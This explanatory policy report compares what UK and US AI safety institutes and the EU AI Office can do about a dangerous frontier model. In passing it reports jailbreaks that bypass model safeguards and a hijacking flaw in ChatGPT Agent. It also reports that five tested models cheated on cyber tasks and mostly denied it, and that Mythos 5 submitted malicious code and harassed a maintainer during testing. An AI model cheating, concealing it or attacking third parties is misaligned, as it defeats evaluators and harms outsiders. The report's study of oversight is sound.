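# What governments can do about a dangerous AI model: the powers of AI safety institutes and AI regulators

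## What separates a safety institute from a regulator

Governments oversee the most advanced AI models through two kinds of public body. A safety institute tests and studies the models but has no legal power to compel the companies that make them. A statute empowers a regulator to demand documents, order changes to a product or penalise a company that refuses. Britain and the United States each have an institute, while the European Union has a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. All three deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

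Suppose an AI company finds that a model it released last month will write working cyberattacks if a user words the request in a certain way, and it tells the government. An official at a safety institute can ask for details, offer to test the model, suggest a repair and warn ministers, but cannot order the company to act. An official at a regulator can start the same way, but if the company stalls, the regulator can require it to hand over its records, repair the model or take it off the market, and can fine it. The company knows this before it reports the problem, so the regulator's powers may also affect how much the company tells the government.

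The case is close to real events. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. In June 2026 the US government received a warning much like the imagined one, though not from the developer. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) described reports that Amazon had told the Trump administration of a way to bypass the protections on Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

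### Models, weights and the off switch

A model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions in response to a user's input. To train it, the developer runs the program on vast amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights. The weights determine nearly everything the model can do. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

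Most leading developers keep the model file private and sell access to the model. A customer's software sends a request over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer receives only the answer. A chatbot on a website works the same way. A model offered like this is called a hosted model.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping people do harm. Developers train models to refuse some requests, run separate filters over questions and answers, and close the accounts of customers who misuse them. A jailbreak is a way round these measures. Often the user only has to reword a request, for example by presenting an attack as a classroom exercise or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. A jailbreak mostly exposes an ability that was already in the model's weights, so a quick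 repair usually means putting a better filter in front of a model that is as capable as before. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, conceded that safeguards at the time could not stop a determined person, who might break them or exploit poorly secured weights.

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can switch the model off by refusing requests. It can do this for everybody, for one account or for one country, and it can replace the model with an older one. This takes hours at most. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. By 12:25 the next morning, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, was reporting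 that the company had disabled its two newest models for all customers.

Ending public access to a hosted model leaves its weights intact, so the developer can keep running it internally or restore access later. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights and cannot turn off the copies running on other people's machines.

### The three main bodies

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, making the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Peter Kyle (2025), then the minister in charge of the department, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 to stress risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In July 2026 the prime minister divided the department's work among other ministries, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of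 government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). No Act of Parliament created the institute. Its founding document is a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament, which states that the institute is "not a regulator".

The US body dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), in support of an executive order that President Biden had just signed, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By November 2026 the name had changed again, according to its web page,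 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name fits an order for the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. This report calls the body "the US center" throughout. Its duties rest on executive decisions, and no statute lists them, though a June 2026 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a center of this kind by law.

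The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024 and gave the office its tasks, which include evaluating models and investigating possible breaches of the rules. The power to compel comes from a separate law, the EU AI Act, whose enforcement powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026. Formally, these powers belong to the Commission as a whole, and the office investigates and helps prepare its decisions.

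### From hearing about a danger to punishing it

A government that wants to act on the developer's telephone call may need up to six powers: to receive information, demand more, test the model, order a fix, restrict or halt the model, and punish the company. It may skip steps or take them in another order. Each power has its own legal basis, so a body can hold one of these powers without holding the next.

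A developer can voluntarily give a government information without any new law, within the limits of privacy and competition law, and the UK institute's founding paper planned for this kind of sharing. Reporting becomes binding only when a statute specifies who must report, what they must report and what happens if they fail to. The EU imposes such a duty early, requiring a company to notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Britain is still considering one. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* promised only to look at how the government could identify serious AI incidents and near misses and have them reported.

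The company's first account will probably be incomplete. It may describe the jailbreak but leave out how many customers had already found it, or when staff first noticed. An institute can ask for the missing details, but a regulator can send an information request, which is a formal demand for documents or data with a penalty for refusing or misleading. Without the penalty, the request would not be binding and the company could ignore it.

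Someone then has to check whether the company's description is right. Anyone with an account can probe a hosted model through the API, but a thorough test requires more, such as a version with the safeguards removed, generous usage limits and engineers who will answer questions. Institutes get these through voluntary agreements, from which the developer may lawfully withdraw. NIST's list of the US center's tasks also describes the center's agreements with developers as "voluntary". To make testing compulsory, a law must give the public body a right of access to the model and penalize companies that refuse access.

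If the test confirms the danger, the next step is to fix it. An institute can show the developer what it found and recommend a remedy, which a sensible developer will often adopt, but the decision stays with the company. The UK institute's founding paper said the institute would not be responsible for release decisions or certify a model as safe. A regulator can order a remedy, for example by requiring the company to add a filter or limit cyber-related requests to vetted customers. The order is binding only if a statute authorises it and the facts meet the statute's conditions, typically a breach of the rules or a risk above some threshold. The company can usually contest both points in court, where the regulator can use the documents and test results from the earlier steps as evidence.

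A restriction goes further than a repair and might limit the model to certain customers or uses, or stop its sale entirely. The broadest restriction is a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop offering, running or training a model. A law that covers one of these activities may not cover the others. For instance, a power over products on the market does not automatically extend to a model still in training. EU product law also distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which aims to get back what customers already have. The distinction nearly disappears for a hosted model, because customers never had a copy of it.

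Punishment comes last. A fine penalizes a company for what it has already done and does not by itself make the model safer, but in an emergency the threat of one gives the company a reason to obey the information request or the repair order while there is still time. A regulator can impose a fine only on the grounds set out in the statute and only up to the statutory limit. The EU limit in this field is 3% of global annual turnover, so a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

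The EU now has the full range of enforcement powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission notice, lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, mandatory risk mitigation, fines, and restriction, withdrawal or recall. Under the notice, the office in Brussels prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in effect structured conversations with the developer, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The office and the institute in London might therefore act almost identically at first. They differ when a developer refuses to cooperate, because the office can then use its formal powers.

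### Legal power, borrowed power and influence

The EU's powers come from a law that legislators wrote with AI models in mind. The law names the body that may act, the companies it may act against and the orders it may give.

Governments without such a law sometimes borrow one that legislators wrote for another purpose. A borrowed power is legally binding, and a government can use it quickly because the statute is already in force, but it can fit the danger poorly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the two Anthropic models. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as the digital-policy project CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone in order to comply. The order therefore affected millions of harmless users, yet its terms did not cover an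 American criminal with a jailbreak. Export law restricts access by nationality and destination, which do not determine who is dangerous in the imagined case.

Governments can influence developers informally, without a statute. A developer may follow a government's advice because it respects the testers, wants public contracts or fears that refusing will bring on legislation. Britain relies heavily on this kind of influence. In October 2026 Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's independent evaluations. Companies could ignore both statements without breaking the law.

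Influence can still matter, and it varies between formally similar bodies. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with those for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US center. This is decent evidence that developers read the UK institute's findings and act on some of them, but weaker evidence that they would hold back a profitable model on the institute's advice alone, as the imagined case might require.

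The US center's position is odder, because it sits inside the department that issued the June order. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but its evaluations had little effect on the decision, and neither federal agencies nor frontier developers are legally obliged to listen to it. The officials who best understood the model worked for the same Commerce Secretary as those who could legally restrict it, but could only try to persuade them.

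## How the UK and US institutes gain access without legal force

A safety institute that wants to test an unreleased hosted model has to ask the developer for access. Developers usually agree, and the two sides then settle what the testers may use, when, and what happens to the results. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can refuse any part of it.

### The agreement

By May 2026 the US center had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments after release and research on AI security, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The center had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, so a new administration changed the terms of testing without going to Congress.

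The UK institute (AISI) works in much the same way. For example, it has a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. The UK and US institutes also have a memorandum with each other for sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer.

In September 2026 the UK institute lost access to new models for a few weeks. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new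 frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Britain had no legal claim to the models in the meantime. An agreement with a developer gives a government access only while the developer is willing to honour it, and in this case the US government had given two developers a reason not to honour theirs.

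### What the testers receive

A developer may give testers early API access with the safeguards in place, or a version with the safeguards removed. In July 2026, the UK institute ran a cyber test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and with internet access, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

Neither arrangement requires the weights to leave the developer's computers. This protects the weights, which are very valuable, but it also lets the developer end the test at any time.

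With an open-weight model, an institute can download the file. The US center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and in July NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The center therefore has freer access to leading Chinese models than to most American ones. These models also give a delayed indication of what frontier models can do. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

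No statute sets how long testing lasts. If a developer supplies a model a week before launch, the testers have a week, unless the developer chooses to postpone the launch. Agreements that cover testing after release give them more time, but by then customers are already using the model.

### Running the test

Testers looking for chemical or biological dangers often try to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a person beyond what they already know. The US center has worked on this with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, under a research and development agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the first product, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject. Most earlier tests used openly harmful requests, while DualChem asks realistic questions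 whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically got about half right, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The company keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely circulated tests, which makes their scores meaningless.

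Models can also spoil a test by cheating. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK institute checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Someone therefore has to check how a model got its score.

Testing a model can be dangerous. In the July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of its test design. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped. By 1 October the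 institute could resume most of its evaluations. The pause covered the September releases, so Britain could not have run its most demanding cyber tests on the new models before launch even if the companies had shared them.

### What happens when testers find a danger

The testers report the danger to the developer, which can then fix it quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI said the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

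Both sides gained from that repair, which cost the company little. If the developer disagrees with a finding or thinks the remedy too expensive, the institute can argue its case, warn ministers or other agencies, and publish, but it cannot delay the release. The US government did delay the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, but the center was again only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. In most cases where an institute clearly changed something, the developer repaired a model and went on selling it.

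Publishing its findings gives an institute some leverage, since customers, journalists and legislators can read them. But an institute without a statutory basis can publish only as long as its own government lets it.

### Money, staff and results

Congress gave the US center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer put the US figure at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million federal loan that the center is spending over two years. It calculated that the UK institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff.

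The UK institute also has better connections within government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. The institute's findings reach the NCSC and inform the work of regulators that do have legal powers.

The difference in resources may explain why the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited vulnerabilities only to the UK institute, since a small team can examine fewer models in the time a developer allows. But the credits are a rough measure, because developers choose what to include, and the ChatGPT Agent case shows that the center can find serious flaws.

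### The US center's exposure to its own government

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took the description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

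In June officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause and complained that the center was withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

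The center has continued to publish some work. It released at least one report on a foreign competitor, the GLM-5.2 assessment of 17 July. It can evidently also still publish advice on how to test, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring uplift. The pause matters most for American models, because outsiders cannot download them and repeat the work.

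Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News reported that he resigned, while Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The White House has also become more involved in the center's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

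Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. There is a reasonable argument for the move, because the center had little influence inside the Commerce Department. But Cairncross's office also asked developers in September to withhold models from the UK institute. The center now answers in part to an official with a stake in who tests which models, and it has no statute to cite if he dislikes a result.

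### What changed with the name

The center became CAISSI between 29 September and 12 October 2026. President Trump signed the order on the government's terminology, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and Reuters was using the center's new name by 12 October. The order probably prompted the change, but NIST gives no date or separate legal instrument for it on the center's page.

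The center gained no new authority. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions alone, and the center's tasks still rely on voluntary agreements and standards. Those tasks include representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is awkward for a body that other countries might want to trust as a neutral tester.

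### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the center a statutory basis. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in the last week of June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. To become law, it would also need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers for both classified and unclassified evaluations, while the present center's task list mentions only unclassified ones. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.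 Such access might have given the people who tested Anthropic's models more influence over the June 2026 decision to restrict them.

The bill expressly denies the center any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority, so the center could not demand a model or a document, order a fix or delay a release. A developer that declined to sign an agreement could continue as before.

Under the bill, if a company gave the center information, no federal, state, local or tribal authority could use it to regulate the company's related activity, and the center could not make it public without the company's consent. A company that had discovered a jailbreak in its model could therefore describe it to the center in full without giving regulators evidence to use against it. If the company then refused to fix the model, a regulator would have to build its case from other sources. It is unclear whether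 the ban would cover the center's own test results, since the center would produce them itself but only with a model the company had supplied.

Transformer argued that a statute would help insulate the center from politics. That is right about abolition, because an administration could not quietly close a body that Congress had ordered it to maintain, at least until the law expired after five years. The bill would protect the center's leadership and reports less, because it gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal and lets the director decide what to publish. A White House could still remove a director after four days and appoint one who chose not to publish the center's reports.

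The bill would authorise $20 million a year and let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called the money insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. Congress would still have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

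### Britain's promised legislation

The UK government has been promising a law since July 2024. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative programme, said ministers would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

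The government's commitments in autumn 2026 were weaker. On 22 September the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal technical standards. The Cabinet Office's work on incident reporting might eventually lead to a duty to report accidents to the government. None of these steps would entitle the institute to see a model, and it still has no statutory powers.

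Kyle's version would have gone further, because a company bound by its testing agreement could not choose to skip testing a model. The government would still need someone to punish refusals. It could give that job to the institute, which would make the institute a regulator, or to another body that relied on the institute's technical work.

### Whether expertise can replace compulsion

Neither the UK institute nor the US one has legal power over developers, but their results have differed. The UK institute has more people, more money and closer ties to its head of government, and developers credit it with more discoveries. This is good evidence that skill and political backing matter a great deal. A legal right to inspect a model would be of little use to a body that did not know what to look for. Developers who cooperate can also give help that is hard to write into an order, such as having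 an engineer explain how a safeguard works, and some might give less of it to a body that could fine them.

But in most of the successes, the developer had its own reasons to act. Fixing a security flaw protects customers and the company's reputation, usually at modest cost. A developer that holds back a finished model could lose months of revenue and its lead over competitors.

The September episode is harder for defenders of the voluntary approach to answer, because the UK institute lost access for a reason that didn't depend on doubts about its competence. A British right to test models before their release in the UK would have given the companies a legal reason to resist the White House's request, though they might also have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Even without a power to halt anything, such a right would close the most obvious gap in the present arrangement while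 preserving most of it.

The US center's other problem is its dependence on the administration, which power over developers would not have solved. To be independent, it would need a director whom the White House could not dismiss at will and a duty to publish its findings, and H.R. 9363 provides neither.

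## How the White House shapes releases by request and accord

The US center cannot delay a release, but in June 2026 the White House delayed one by request. OpenAI had planned to open its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. After officials asked it to hold back, the company gave the model to a small group of customers first.

No statute required OpenAI to agree. The request came within weeks of an executive order on advanced AI models. An executive order instructs federal agencies but can impose duties on a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power.

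### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after a long argument inside the administration. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have required government review of new models. The White House then postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The privacy association IAPP cited a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, while a group around the technology investor David Sacks put innovation first. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily, and the final order is close to that.

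Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which covers new models, deals only with cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on making a pathogen would not qualify. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. NIST, the US center's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

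The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and a public launch.

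The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the tests are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

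Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to create a licence, but they can still use other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already had. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, called the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the clause. The actions did conflict with the clause's spirit, but its wording did not rule them out.

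### The framework nobody outside has read

A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House called them to a briefing. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

The White House has not published its AI framework. On 9 September, a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Several senators had already written to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress.

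Because the terms are secret, a smaller developer that missed the briefing may have to decide whether to join the scheme without having seen them. The order calls for limits on how the government may use what it learns from a model, but outsiders cannot see those limits. A company that has found a dangerous jailbreak, for example, would want to know whether the NSA could pass the evidence to the officials who issue export controls.

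### How OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due. The company said, in statements quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a broad launch.

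The request went further than the order, which describes the government examining a model before trusted partners receive it. In this case the partners already had the model, and officials were delaying its release to everyone else. The framework meant to govern such reviews did not yet exist, so OpenAI had no published test to pass and no date by which to expect an answer.

### Whether this amounts to approval before release

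The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system, because it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The release of GPT-5.6 supports much of this argument. OpenAI had finished the model but waited to release it until officials agreed, and Altman's annoyance suggests that the company would not have waited otherwise.

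OpenAI's reason for complying is less certain. The think tank believes the company had drawn a lesson from the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but developers were already worried about compulsion before then. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The export controls on Anthropic then gave them an example of such a step.

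The evidence is thinner for later models. The September request to put US testing ahead of British testing covered every new frontier model, so Washington seems to have expected by then to look at each one. But there is no public sign that officials delayed or formally cleared the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September. A week later OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. An Associated Press story, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), presented the halt as the company's decision and mentioned no government request.

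GPT-5.6 is the only well-documented case of something like approval, and routine review of later models is likely. Only a developer's refusal would show how much control the government really has, and no refusal is publicly known.

A company that refused would break no rule in the order, which contains no penalty, but the government could use other powers against it. The Commerce Department could impose export controls again. The Defense Department has been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides are fighting over it in court. A company that refused might also lose business, since Taft suggested that the classified tests could shape future procurement standards. Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure on companies that stayed out while their competitors took part.

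A request gives a company fewer procedural protections than a licensing law would. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal a refusal. The executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it over a delay.

### The accord of 29 September

The administration next addressed how companies police themselves. On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US center, did not sign.

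The meeting followed a series of security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. The accord reflects concern about such incidents. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company promises controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists internal monitoring as the second layer. An independent external auditor then assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board reviews the internal and external reports.

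Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. The outside audit could still be an improvement, because an auditor with access to internal records might find problems that a government tester with a week of API access would miss. But the reports go to the company's board. If an auditor found the jailbreak from the imagined case, none of the four commitments would require the company to tell the government or hold back the model.

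Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump promised a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. By 4 October he had announced the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

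The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out what they agreed:

| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
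| Basic company standards that those controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Missing a deadline carries no penalty. The promise about the board is especially weak, since the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan pointed out, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had completed an audit.

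The dates make failure easier to see. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists and competitors can say so, and the administration can raise it at the next meeting. This pressure is much weaker than what OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6, when the government stood between the company and its customers.

### Why the administration prefers a voluntary system

The order attributes America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. On the day of the accord, Trump said that he would never stifle the technology and that there would be no second place in the race with China. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

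Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could pursue people who misused them. The first argument is weak because his own order directs the NSA to assess models, and the UK institute has repeatedly found flaws that developers then fixed. Prosecution may deter some criminals, but it happens after the attack.

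A better argument for the voluntary approach is that it is fast. The agencies wrote a framework in 60 days, and they can presumably revise it whenever models change. Congress has moved far more slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the September meeting that consensus in Congress was "elusive" and that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

The companies have mostly cooperated. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order, although OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start after signing it. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

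### The critics' objections

Some critics think the system requires too little of the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned trusting companies so much to police themselves when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

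The Center for American Progress worries more about the president's power. It argues that without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold up a company's release to help a competitor in which his family had invested. It does not allege that either has happened. It also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

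Concern about favouritism extends beyond the left. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute objected in June to the government helping to choose trusted partners. He was warmer about the accord, which leaves more to the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), he called it in many ways a positive step but said it left questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

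The two sets of objections are largely compatible. The accord is weak because the government can do nothing if a company breaks it, while the request to OpenAI was strong because the government had just used export law against a competitor and no published rule limited what officials could ask for next. The administration could address part of the second set of objections without Congress by publishing who decides, how long a review may last and how a developer can challenge the result, while keeping the cyber tests classified.

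## How the EU AI Office obtains information and tests models

The EU AI Office's demands follow published rules, unlike the White House's request over GPT-5.6. The EU AI Act specifies which companies the office may question, what it may demand and what each demand must contain. A company with a dangerous model can therefore look up what is likely to happen if it contacts the office and what could happen if it does not.

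### Which models the Act covers

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider", wherever the company is based. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, as IAPP explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

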